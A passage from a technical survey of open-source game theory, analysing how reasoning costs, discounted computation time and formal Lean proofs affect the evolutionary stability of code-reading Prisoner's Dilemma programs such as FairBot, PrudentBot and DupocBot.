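The model is a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, in which programs read each other's source code. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1, as before, but now raises the opponent's by only 2. The model deducts e from a program's payoff for each level of reasoning, and Garrabrant calls the number of levels the program's depth. CooperateBot and DefectBot do no reasoning and have depth 0. FairBot looks for a proof about its opponent's action and has depth 1. PrudentBot has depth 2 because its test against DefectBot relies on a statement about what Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove. The table shows payoffs after this deduction.

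| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 − e | 1 − e | 2 − e | 2 − e |
| PrudentBot | 3 − 2e | 1 − 2e | 2 − 2e | 2 − 2e |

For small e, the best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot, which gets the same cooperation with half the penalty. The best reply to FairBot is CooperateBot, and the best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot. DefectBot is also the best reply to itself, so two DefectBots are the only pair in which each program is a best reply to the other.

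Garrabrant believes this holds for all modal agents, not just these four. It would follow if every program that wins an opponent's cooperation had a shallower substitute that also wins it, since a player could then always get cooperation with less modeling. He did not prove that such a substitute always exists.

### The cooperative mixture

Let c, d, f and p be the population shares of CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. Against a random opponent,

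- CooperateBot earns 2c + 2f,
- DefectBot earns 1 + 2c,
- FairBot earns 2 − d − e,
- PrudentBot earns 1 + 2c + f + p − 2e.

Without DefectBots, CooperateBot earns 2 − 2p, FairBot earns 2 − e and PrudentBot earns 2 + c − 2e. CooperateBot and FairBot do equally well when p = e/2, and FairBot and PrudentBot do equally well when c = e. When both conditions hold, FairBot makes up the remaining 1 − 3e/2 of the population, and everyone earns 2 − e, the same as in a population of only FairBots.

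With e = 0.1, the mixture contains 10 per cent CooperateBots, 5 per cent PrudentBots and 85 per cent FairBots, and everyone earns 1.9. A DefectBot would earn only 1.2. In general, it would earn 1 + 2e, so the mixture is a Nash equilibrium as long as e is at most 1/3.

The two other equilibria both yield a payoff of only 1. One consists entirely of DefectBots. The other has a share e of FairBots and 1 − e of DefectBots. In that mix, a FairBot gains a point each time it meets another FairBot, just often enough to offset its modelling cost.

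When e is below 1/4, the four programs have no further equilibria. CooperateBot and DefectBot can't coexist in one, because they earn the same only when FairBots make up exactly half the population, and PrudentBot then earns more than either. Without CooperateBots, PrudentBot loses an extra e for no benefit, so only DefectBot and FairBot can remain. An equilibrium with CooperateBots and no DefectBots must also include both FairBots and PrudentBots. If FairBot were missing, DefectBot would do better than CooperateBot, and if PrudentBot were missing, CooperateBot would do better than FairBot.

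A reader of Garrabrant's analysis found another equilibrium, for e between 1/4 and 1/3, that contains all four programs and has a payoff of 1 + 2e. In this range, PrudentBot's penalty for modeling its opponent is so large that PrudentBot no longer prevents CooperateBot and DefectBot from coexisting.

The cooperative mixture meets only the weakest of the conditions for survival. If every resident randomises in these proportions, with e = 0.1, and a few pure CooperateBots appear, the CooperateBots earn 1.9 against residents, the same as residents earn against each other. But against a CooperateBot, another CooperateBot earns 2 and a resident earns only 1.955. The mixture therefore fails the tie-breaking condition and is not even neutrally stable.

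### Why no cheaper program breaks it

Garrabrant argues that no modal agent earns more than 2 − e against the mixture. The only programs of depth 0 are CooperateBot and DefectBot. No program of depth 2 or more can do better than PrudentBot, which already earns the most possible from each of the three programs (3 from CooperateBot and 2 from each of the others). A program that earned more than 2 − e would therefore need depth 1. It would have to cooperate with FairBot, because most of its opponents are FairBots, and defect against CooperateBot, because that is the only way to earn more than FairBot does.

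No program of depth 1 can do both, because it can't reliably tell FairBot from CooperateBot. The proof uses PA+1, which assumes PA's consistency:

1. Suppose a depth-1 program cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. PA+1 is strong enough to verify both facts.
2. PA+1 can also reason about a strange case in which PA proves its own inconsistency. PA would then prove that every statement has a proof, including the statement that FairBot's opponent cooperates.
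3. In that case, PA would prove that FairBot cooperates with everyone, exactly as CooperateBot does. A depth-1 program, which considers only what PA proves about its opponent's actions, would treat the two alike.
4. Since PA+1 knows that the program treats them differently, it could conclude that the strange case never occurs. This amounts to PA+1 proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids.

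Barasz and colleagues had already shown that a modal agent can tell FairBot from CooperateBot only by checking how each acts against a third program. PrudentBot also needs its second level of reasoning to cooperate with its own copies.

Garrabrant's argument rules out programs that do strictly better, but not those that tie. JustBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, also has depth 1. It earns 2 from all three programs, so its net payoff equals FairBot's and it could drift into the population.

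### Who pays for punishment

FairBot gives up e of its payoff to detect defectors and deny them cooperation. DefectBots become scarce as a result, which benefits CooperateBot without it giving up e. Garrabrant compares this to defecting against the FairBots. PrudentBot gives up a further e to detect programs that fail to punish, and FairBot avoids that loss by leaving the detection to PrudentBot.

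Garrabrant's mixture stops at the second level, without a program to punish FairBot or another to punish those that spare FairBot, because punishing CooperateBot earns points. With e = 0.1, a PrudentBot that plays 100 matches meets about 10 CooperateBots and earns an extra point from each, which offsets the 10 more points it loses to modelling than FairBot does. A CooperateBot saves 10 points over 100 matches but loses 2 points to each of the 5 PrudentBots it meets.

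Boyd and Richerson argued in 1992 that "moralistic" strategies, which punish both those who fail to cooperate and those who fail to punish, can stabilise almost any behaviour that leaves each player at least as well off as they could guarantee alone. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton discuss this argument in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* and suggest that complexity costs would narrow the range of such behaviours. If complying is only slightly better than being punished, a simpler strategy can save more in complexity costs than it loses to punishment.

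PrudentBot punishes without such a threat, but it depends on having CooperateBots to exploit. If their share of the population falls below e, PrudentBot earns less than FairBot and declines.

### Cycles around the mixture

Garrabrant then simulated a population in which each of the four programs grows in proportion to its numbers and its payoff, as in the replicator equation. A population of only DefectBots is stable. When no CooperateBots are present, FairBot earns more than DefectBot only if FairBots and PrudentBots together exceed a share e of the population, so the equilibrium with a share e of FairBots is a tipping point. Van Veelen and Garcia likewise found that DefectBot has an invasion barrier when states carry a cost.

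As e falls, fewer starting points lead to defection. For small e, nearly all the simulated populations that began with all four programs entered a large cycle, and they consisted almost entirely of FairBots most of the time. In each cycle, a tiny group of CooperateBots slowly grew, PrudentBots spread by exploiting them, and FairBots replaced the PrudentBots once there was little left to exploit. DefectBots stayed very rare.

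The payoffs explain why DefectBot rarely profits from the CooperateBots. Both DefectBot and PrudentBot exploit CooperateBot, but PrudentBot also cooperates with FairBot and its own copies. PrudentBot therefore earns f + p − 2e more than DefectBot, where f and p are the population shares of FairBot and PrudentBot. It does better whenever those shares add up to more than 2e, which is 20 per cent when e = 0.1.

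In a second simulation, new players arrived one at a time, and each permanently adopted whichever modal agent did best against the existing population. Unless the population began with very few FairBots and PrudentBots, the newcomers kept choosing among FairBot, PrudentBot and CooperateBot and never chose DefectBot.

In the first simulation, the population slowly spiralled away from the cooperative mixture. Garrabrant saw this spiral only in simulation, but a calculation that is not in his analysis confirms it. Without DefectBots, the replicator equation gives

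- growth rate of CooperateBot = e − 2p + cp − ec + ep,
- growth rate of PrudentBot = c − e + cp − ec + ep.

When e, c and p are all small, the first two terms in each line dominate. Those terms alone form the Lotka–Volterra equations for a prey and its predator, with CooperateBot as the prey. Their solutions follow closed loops around the equilibrium, so the smaller terms determine whether the loops widen or shrink.

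Multiplying each program's growth rate by its share gives the rate at which that share changes. The derivatives of these rates at c = e and p = e/2 are as follows.

| | Effect of more CooperateBots | Effect of more PrudentBots |
|---|---|---|
| On the change in CooperateBot | −e²/2 | −2e(1 − e) |
| On the change in PrudentBot | (e/2)(1 − e/2) | e² |

The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is e²/2. The determinant is e²(1 − 3e/2), which is positive and much larger than the square of the trace. Small deviations therefore spiral outward from the equilibrium, growing at the rate e²/4. With e = 0.1, each cycle takes about 68 units of time and increases the distance from equilibrium by about 19 per cent. With e = 0.01, a cycle takes about 630 units and increases the distance by only 1.6 per cent. DefectBot can't spread during these early swings, because its share shrinks at the rate 1 − 3e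 near the mixture.

The swings never settle at a fixed size while DefectBots are absent. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) cites a theorem that a replicator equation with three strategies can't have an isolated cycle that attracts nearby populations. The population therefore comes closer and closer to containing a single program at a time. In the later turns, it spends about 1 − 2e of each turn near pure FairBot (80 per cent when e = 0.1), and each turn lasts about 2.25 times as long as the one before. DefectBot grows during the CooperateBot phase, but if e is below about 0.29, it loses more during the long FairBot phase than it gains.

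### Other ways to charge for reasoning

The number of levels in a program's code is only a rough measure of its reasoning, but the mixture doesn't require PrudentBot's penalty to be exactly twice FairBot's. If FairBot's payoff is reduced by a and PrudentBot's by a larger amount b, the same calculation gives a share b − a of CooperateBots and a/2 of PrudentBots, and everyone earns 2 − a. DefectBot cannot invade as long as b is below (1 + a)/2. For example, if the penalties are 0.1 for FairBot and 0.4 for PrudentBot, CooperateBots make up 30 per cent of the population and everyone earns 1.9. A larger penalty for PrudentBot therefore allows more free riders without lowering anyone's payoff. The spiral remains outward, with a trace of a(b − a)/2.

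Readers of Garrabrant's analysis proposed making the penalty for modeling an opponent depend on the length of the opponent's code or of the proof. CooperateBot is very short, and proving that it cooperates takes almost no work, whereas two FairBots must find a proof that deals with their mutual dependence. Similarly, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* allows a program's search limit to rise with the length of its opponent's code.

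This change can reverse the spiral. Suppose that FairBot and PrudentBot pay only a fraction s of their usual cost when they meet CooperateBot. The mixture barely moves: with e = 0.1 and s = 0, it has about 9 per cent CooperateBots, 4.5 per cent PrudentBots and 86 per cent FairBots. But the trace becomes

e²(s − ½)/(1 + (1 − s)e),

which is negative if s is below one half. FairBot now earns more when CooperateBots are common, which dampens their growth, so a population that starts near the mixture returns to it.

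PrudentBot may not get this discount if its search is bounded, because it would use up its limit looking for a nonexistent proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. If FairBot alone gets the discount, the threshold for s at e = 0.1 falls from 50 to about 44 per cent. If modelling effort were measured by proof length, FairBot's discount against CooperateBot could easily be larger, so the outward spiral may come from measuring effort by depth.

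CliqueBot, which is outside the modal class, compares source code and proves nothing, so a penalty on depth wouldn't affect it. It remains an ESS here as long as comparing source code lowers its payoff by less than 1. It can't enter the cooperative mixture while rare, because it earns 3 from CooperateBots but only 1 from everyone else. But a population that starts with enough identical CliqueBots need not reach Garrabrant's cycle.

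### Mutation and finite populations

Without PrudentBot, Garrabrant's model has the same form as an earlier model of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*. Their model includes Tit-for-Tat, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and deducts from Tit-for-Tat's payoff for its complexity. In an endless match, Tit-for-Tat earns the same average payoffs as FairBot.

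Toupo and colleagues analysed this model for infinitely large populations, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Without mutations, CooperateBot replaces Tit-for-Tat and then DefectBot takes over, for any positive cost. The same happens with Garrabrant's payoffs if PrudentBot is absent. DefectBot therefore stays rare in his simulations because PrudentBot can exploit CooperateBots first.

Mutation can preserve cooperation without PrudentBot. Toupo and colleagues let one of the three programs occasionally mutate into one of the others and found stable cycles for all six possible directions of mutation. These cycles exist even when the cost and the mutation rate are arbitrarily small, provided the two are suitably related. With a cost of 0.04 and an 8 per cent chance that a DefectBot's offspring becomes a CooperateBot, cooperative programs predominated for most of the cycle, with only brief spikes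 of DefectBots. For many parameter values, however, a population made up entirely or almost entirely of DefectBots was also stable, so the outcome depended on the starting population. When all three programs could mutate into one another, the cycle was the only long-run outcome for some combinations of cost and mutation rate.

Imhof and colleagues found that finite populations cycle from DefectBot to Tit-for-Tat to CooperateBot and back. DefectBot is the only strict Nash equilibrium among the three, but the population can spend almost all its time at Tit-for-Tat.

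Garrabrant's simulations have no mutation, but the outward spiral is so slow that even rare mutations would reverse it. Suppose a fraction m of the population switches to one of the four programs at random in each unit of time. Extending the earlier linear calculation shows that, for small e, the spiral turns inward once m exceeds about 2e³/3. With e = 0.1, that is about 0.07 per cent of the population per unit of time. If m exceeded roughly 3e²/4, the stable state near pure DefectBot would also disappear, because new FairBots and PrudentBots would arrive faster than selection eliminates them.

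In a finite population without mutation, chance is a greater threat than the spiral. At e = 0.01, the equilibrium share of PrudentBots is 0.5 per cent, or half a player in a population of 100. If the last PrudentBot disappears, CooperateBots start to replace the FairBots, and DefectBot can spread once CooperateBots make up nearly half the population. When the modelling cost is very small, the population therefore needs to be large or have a steady supply of new PrudentBots.

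The payoff lost by observing others also matters in larger groups. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) studies groups of five made up of cooperators, defectors and excluders, who give up some payoff to observe the others and shut defectors out. The three types cycle when observation reduces the excluders' payoff only slightly, but defectors can take over the whole population when the reduction exceeds a certain level.

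### Reasoning costs in games with many possible actions

DiGiovanni and colleagues applied a reasoning cost to programs that choose among a continuous range of actions. In their main example, players 1 and 2 choose numbers a₁ and a₂, and player 1 earns

a₁(κa₂ + m − a₁),

where m is positive and κ measures how much one player's action helps or harms the other. Player 2's payoff has the same form. Some programs always play a fixed action. Others, which the paper calls rational, maximise their own payoff plus α times the opponent's, so a positive α is altruistic and a negative α is spiteful. Players know each other's programs before they act.

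Earlier research had allowed only rational programs and found a single ESS, with α = κ/(2 − κ). When κ = 0.5 and m = 1, two selfish players each choose 2/3 and earn about 0.444. At the stable value α = 1/3, each chooses 0.75 and earns about 0.469, closer to the 0.5 each would earn if both chose 1. A preference that the opponent knows works as a commitment because it changes how the opponent responds.

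DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that this result no longer holds when fixed-action programs can compete, because several programs are neutrally stable and none is an ESS. If reasoning also reduces rational programs' payoffs by any amount, the only ESS is the program that always plays the Nash equilibrium action for selfish players.

This matches Garrabrant's finding that DefectBot is the only pure equilibrium. It doesn't rule out something like his cooperative mixture, because their stability tests apply to populations that consist of a single strategy.

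Reasoning can become worthwhile again when players face several games. A fixed-action program is then penalized for each distinct action it uses, while a rational program applies one value of α to every game. The simulations used two games, 10 players and 30 rounds of learning, in which players usually switched to the best reply to a randomly chosen opponent. The penalty for reasoning was 0.00001. When κ was −0.5 in one game and 0.5 in the other, a penalty of 0.0015 per action was enough to make rational programs with other-regarding preferences take over at every tested mix of the two games. At lower penalties per action, populations often oscillated between selfish rational programs and fixed actions that were best replies to them.

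The penalty in this example is 150 times the cost of reasoning, which DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge might seem unrealistic. They argue that developing a general decision procedure could take a small, one-off effort, while learning a separate rule for each situation and recognising when to use it would take more effort each time. The return of rational programs did not always help the players. Total payoffs were highest when the harmful game made up at most 70 per cent of play, but were close to their minimum when it made up 90 per cent.

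## Programs that lose payoff by deciding late

A program that reads its opponent's source code may have to run that code to find out what it does. Waiting for the result lets the program cooperate with cooperators and defect against everyone else. But if two programs each wait for the other, as when they simulate each other, neither will ever act.

Tennenholtz kept programs from running forever by banning loops, and ε-grounded FairBot avoids infinite regress by occasionally cooperating without simulating its opponent. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows any program, including those that run forever, and makes payoffs shrink with running time.

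### Fortnow's discount on running time

Fortnow's model is a two-player program game based on a finite game with no negative payoffs. The model multiplies a program's payoff by δ^t, where t is the number of steps the program takes and δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², at which a program loses half its payoff after roughly 700 billion steps. A program that never halts earns 0. If only one program halts, it gets the highest payoff its action could have earned, discounted for its own running time.

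A player's payoff is discounted only for its own running time. Fortnow says the results also hold if the discount depends on both running times, but he did not want to penalise a player for the other's slow program. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) add that a player who finishes early can spend the remaining time on something else. They also note that a faster computer has the same effect as greater patience. If two players' payoffs both halve after a second, but one computer performs a million operations per second and the other a trillion, the player with the faster computer loses a million times less per operation.

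Fortnow's main result is a folk theorem. It applies to any plan for choosing the players' actions, including one that coordinates their random choices, as long as each player's expected payoff is at least a certain minimum. That minimum is the most a player can guarantee when the opponent sees the player's action and picks the most damaging reply. If some outcome of the game gives both players more than their minimums, then for δ close enough to 1 there is a program equilibrium with payoffs as close as desired to the plan's.

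This minimum can be lower than Tennenholtz's threat point. In a game where one player earns 1 if the actions match and the other earns 1 if they differ, either player can secure an expected payoff of one half by randomising. Fortnow's programs are deterministic, so an opponent that runs one to the end can choose its own action in response and hold the program's owner to 0.

In the proof, both players submit the same program, except that each inserts a random string of their own. The program works as follows:

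1. It checks that the opponent's text matches the agreed text, ignoring the random string.
2. If the text matches, it combines the two strings and looks up the planned pair of actions in a table. The combination is uniformly random as long as either string is, so neither player can bias it.
3. If the text differs, it runs the opponent's program to the end and chooses the action that hurts the opponent most.

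A player who submits a different program therefore earns 0 if it never halts and at most the minimum if it does. These equilibria are as fragile as CliqueBot's because the programs must match.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, two matching programs earn 2δ^t each, while a player who switches to DefectBot earns 1. Cooperation is an equilibrium if δ^t is at least one half. Less patient players do better to defect at once. Fortnow gives an example in which one player can always get 1 by a particular action and can never get more, so that player takes the action immediately, however small the discount.

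Fortnow also illustrates the effect of discounting with chess. Suppose a win is worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss 1. If perfect play requires searching the whole game tree, the delay would reduce the value of even a win to less than the payoff from resigning immediately. He argues, without proving it, that discounting would favour searching a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the resulting positions, as people and computers do.

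### Time limits without code reading

Fortnow and Santhanam applied the discount to programs that cannot read each other. They proved that every Nash equilibrium of a finite game survives, with the same payoffs, as the discount becomes negligible. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A program that can't read its opponent always does better by defecting, so discounting alone cannot produce cooperation.

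In a contest to name the largest integer, players can keep more of their payoff by reading each other's code. The winner gets 100, and a tie gives each player 50. The ordinary game has no Nash equilibrium, because any number can be beaten. In Fortnow's version, both programs output 1 if their texts match, and otherwise each runs the other's program and adds 1 to its answer. Both players earn almost 50. Fortnow and Santhanam found that without code reading, both players spend so long producing large numbers that their payoffs fall to 0.

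Seeing an opponent's move also helps little if working out the reply takes too long. In another of their games, Alice names a number and Bob wins if he can factor it. In ordinary game theory, Bob always wins. But Alice has a winning equilibrium if payoffs are discounted over time, factoring is hard on average, and Bob's computer is faster than hers by no more than a polynomial factor.

### Why a discount differs from a fixed charge

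Fortnow's theorem concerns Nash equilibrium, where the time spent punishing a deviator doesn't matter because nobody deviates. Under random matching, a rare cooperative program spends that time in almost every match. The calculations below are illustrations and do not come from a published model. They assume a one-round game in which a "waiting program" reads its opponent, cooperates if the opponent does and otherwise defects. Waiting multiplies its payoff by a factor d, between 0 and 1, while CooperateBot and DefectBot act at once and keep their full payoff. The calculations also assume that two waiting programs cooperate with each other.

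With P = 1, a waiting program earns d against DefectBot, and DefectBot earns 1 against itself. DefectBot is therefore evolutionarily stable for every d below 1. If waiting programs make up a share y of the population, their average payoff is d(1 − y) + 2dy = d(1 + y), while DefectBot still earns 1. Waiting programs spread only if y exceeds (1 − d)/d, which is about 5.3 per cent when d = 0.95. If d is one half or less, they cannot spread at any share.

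Suppose T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, and waiting multiplies a program's payoff by d. A waiting program then earns 0 against DefectBot, the same as DefectBot earns against itself. If waiting programs make up a share y of the population, they average 2dy while DefectBot averages 0, so they can spread from any starting share for any d above 0. With d = 0.95, they take about 54 units of time to grow from 1 per cent to half the population under the replicator equation, compared with 51 if waiting didn't reduce payoffs.

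A fixed penalty does not disappear in this way. If the penalty for reading is 0.05 per match, a program loses 0.05 against DefectBot whether P is 0 or 1. The table gives the population share that waiting programs must exceed to spread among DefectBots.

| Cost of waiting | R = 2, P = 1 | R = 2, P = 0 | R = 11, P = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge of 0.05 | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Discount with d = 0.95 | 5.3% | 0 | 53% |

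The last column adds 9 to every payoff in the first. If waiting subtracts a fixed amount from a program's payoff, this leaves the replicator equation unchanged, because only differences between payoffs matter. A discount removes a proportion of the whole payoff, so adding 9 multiplies the loss from waiting against DefectBot by ten. One therefore has to know what a payoff of zero means before applying a discount. If payoffs are offspring, for example, zero means having none, and it matters whether a delay reduces all of a player's offspring or only the extra ones gained from the game.

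When payoffs are negative, deciding late reduces the loss. If mutual defection gives a payoff of −1, a program that waits and then defects loses only d instead of 1 against DefectBot, so selection favours delay. Fortnow and Santhanam note that negative payoffs should make players procrastinate, and restrict their model to positive payoffs. Fortnow's theorem also excludes the case P = 0, because S is then negative.

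### What happens after waiting programs take over

Even when waiting programs displace DefectBot, CooperateBot can invade as a free rider, because it earns 2 against them while they earn 2d against each other. If the discount applied to both players whenever either was slow, a lone CooperateBot would also earn 2d. It would still gain from meeting its own copies, but its advantage would be only 2(1 − d) times its share of the population, so it would spread much more slowly.

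With P = 0 and d = 0.95, the three programs could coexist at 58 per cent CooperateBots, 9 per cent DefectBots and 33 per cent waiting programs. But the population spirals away from this mixture, and its distance from the mixture roughly doubles with each turn, which takes about 26 units of time. With P = 1, DefectBot can take over permanently if too few waiting programs remain to overcome its invasion barrier.

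PrudentBot can prevent this, as it does with Garrabrant's fixed costs. Suppose FairBot's payoff is multiplied by 0.95 and PrudentBot's by 0.95², because PrudentBot reasons for longer. With P = 1, every program in a mixture of 10.5 per cent CooperateBots, 5 per cent PrudentBots and 84.5 per cent FairBots earns 1.9, while a DefectBot would earn 1.21. Whether costs are fixed or proportional therefore makes little difference to this mixture, but it determines whether cooperators can enter a population of DefectBots.

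Programs that match texts, as in Fortnow's proof, defect against CooperateBot, so it cannot invade them. With P = 1, these programs form an ESS whenever d exceeds one half, but to displace DefectBot they must first exceed its invasion barrier.

The value of d also depends on how two waiting programs stop. If each simulation multiplies the payoff by 0.99 and ε is 5 per cent, two copies of ε-grounded FairBot keep about 83 per cent of their payoff on average. Raising ε to one half lets them keep 98 per cent, but they then cooperate with DefectBot half the time. If the programs have no way to stop, they earn nothing from each other, while a CooperateBot that commits immediately earns 2 from each of them.

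### Models in which timing evolves

Maynard Smith and Price introduced the oldest evolutionary model of timing, the war of attrition. Two players compete, and whoever is willing to wait longer wins. The winner receives a prize of 1, the loser receives a prize of k, and both lose c per unit of time spent waiting. In the evolutionarily stable population, waiting times are distributed exponentially with mean (1 − k)/c, so the prizes affect waiting times only through the difference between them.

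Eriksson, Lindgren and Lundh, in *War of attrition with implicit time cost*, removed the explicit cost and let players who finish sooner play more games. Pairing was random, and the population followed the replicator equation. A player who waits forever earns 0 per unit of time, like a program that never halts in Fortnow's model. The loser's prize matters in its own right, because quick losers can collect it often. In their simulations, waiting times kept cycling when k was 0.1 but settled into a stable distribution when k was 0.3. This is the same contrast as between a discount and a fixed charge, although players here learn nothing by waiting.

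In *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* (Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues, 2020), a slower player is more likely to see the other's move before choosing. Unakafov and colleagues argue that selection in the Prisoner's Dilemma favours the longest reaction time allowed, because defectors want to hide their move and cooperators want to avoid being exploited. Their simulations did not test this, because all players had the same average reaction time.

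They also worked out a one-round case with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which cooperators are slower than defectors and defect if they see the opponent's move first. Once common, such cooperators can resist defectors if they have more than a 62.5 per cent chance of seeing a defector's move first. The model assumes that delay does not reduce payoffs. If it reduced the cooperators' payoffs by 5 per cent, the threshold would rise to about 66 per cent, and rare cooperators still could not enter the population.

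Committing early is an advantage in the other game that Unakafov and colleagues studied. Each player either insists on their own preference or gives way. If one insists and the other gives way, the first gets 4 and the second gets 3. If both insist, each gets 2, and if both give way, each gets 1. They expect selection to favour the shortest reaction time in this game. In simulations of repeated play where one player always saw the other's move before choosing, every population came to consist of players who insisted when they moved first and gave way when they saw the other insist.

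A discount would not eliminate waiting from this game. Suppose some programs insist at once, others wait, and two waiting programs get stuck and earn 0. A waiting program earns 3d against one that insists, which is more than 2 if d exceeds 2/3. With d = 0.95, the population settles at about 18 per cent waiting programs.

Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, let the timing of contributions evolve in groups that must reach a shared target or risk losing everything. Groups were more likely to succeed when they had several rounds, because early contributions encouraged conditional cooperators to join in. But once cooperation was established, selection favoured contributing late, since late contributors are harder to exploit. In the two-round version, when missing the target meant certain loss, contributions were twice as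 likely in the second round as in the first. A contribution reduces payoff by the same amount whether it is made early or late, so the model does not show how much delay would survive if delaying itself greatly reduced payoff.

Timing can also help cooperators without giving them any information. Johnson and Smirnov (2020), in *Temporal assortment of cooperators in the spatial prisoner's dilemma*, placed players on a lattice and let both their move and their time slot evolve. Only neighbours in the same slot played each other. Cooperators took over in 31.4 per cent of runs with one slot and 86.2 per cent with ten. The slots let cooperators cluster in time. This advantage depends on local interaction, so random matching would remove it.

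A literature search found no evolutionary model that combines code reading, random matching and discounted running time, but the search did not cover research on costly deliberation. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, which models a race between development teams, leaves to future work the related question of whether strategies such as Tit-for-Tat would still succeed if each player could either move at once or wait for the other's decision and collect benefits later.

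## Selection among eight code-reading programs, with full and partial information

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, simulated the simpler case in which reading and reasoning carry no penalty. They put eight code-reading programs into a randomly matched population and tracked their shares under the replicator equation. The programs played a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. In their main simulations, every population ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in all of them.

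### Eight programs and what they earn

Two of the programs play a fixed action, four simulate their opponent, and two search for proofs about it. Some come from a 2013 tournament between code-reading programs.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Simulates the opponent against CooperateBot and copies its move |
| DBot | Simulates the opponent against DefectBot and makes the opposite move |
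| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot |
| DupocBot | Cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent cooperates with it; otherwise defects |
| CupodBot | Defects if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent defects against it; otherwise cooperates |

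TitForTatBot has no earlier round to copy from, so it copies a simulated move. MirrorBot, a test program outside the population, copies what its opponent does against MirrorBot.

The next table shows the payoff to the program in each row against the program in each column. The last column, which is not in the study, gives the row program's average payoff against an equal mixture of all eight. An asterisk marks payoffs that depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs.

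| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | TitForTatBot | DBot | OBot | EBot | DupocBot | CupodBot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.63 |
| DBot | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1* | 2 | 0 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.38 |
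| EBot | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1* | 2 | 0.88 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 | 1.88 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.88 |

DupocBot has the highest average, and no opponent exploits it. It earns at least as much as TitForTatBot against every program in the table, and more against OBot and CupodBot.

### Proving the outcomes

Running DupocBot is impractical because it would have to check an enormous number of proofs, so Duclaux and colleagues instead proved what each program does. Some of these proofs are easy. Like FairBot, DupocBot defects against DefectBot. The proof that CooperateBot cooperates has a fixed length, so DupocBot finds it and cooperates if its limit on proof length is high enough.

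Löb's theorem implies that DupocBot cooperates with its own copies. It also implies that two CupodBots defect against each other, as Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) had shown in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. A proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would make it defect, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, around 95 per cent wrongly guessed that they would defect.

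The outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot was harder to determine. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in one program's code gives the other. If this symmetry meant that they always made opposite moves, DupocBot would have to exploit CupodBot, because nothing can exploit DupocBot. Critch and colleagues conjectured this outcome but pointed out a gap in the argument, which is that the swap does not extend to the part of the program that checks proofs.

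Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a proof system that represents the two actions by two symbols. Its axioms state that one symbol equals 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs make opposite moves, and DupocBot earns 3 while CupodBot earns −1.

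They did all this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months and 159,000 lines, most of which language models wrote. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so a proof's reliability doesn't depend on who wrote it, but people still have to check that the definitions describe the intended programs. Of the 36 possible pairings, 34 have complete proofs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes another Lean project, with nine programs, whose automated system re-proved 40 of 45 outcomes.

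The exercise also exposed an error in the earlier paper. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove that its cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but with a high enough limit it defects against everyone. A proof that it defects would also prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", because the "if" part would be false. The program would find that proof and defect, so Löb's theorem applies again.

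### Can a program prove that a search failed?

The two unresolved pairings are DupocBot against EBot and DupocBot against DBot. EBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot. DupocBot would cooperate with EBot if it could prove, within its length limit, that EBot cooperates. But DupocBot defects against DefectBot only because it finds no proof within that limit that DefectBot cooperates. It would therefore have to prove, within the limit, that no such proof exists. The same problem arises with DBot.

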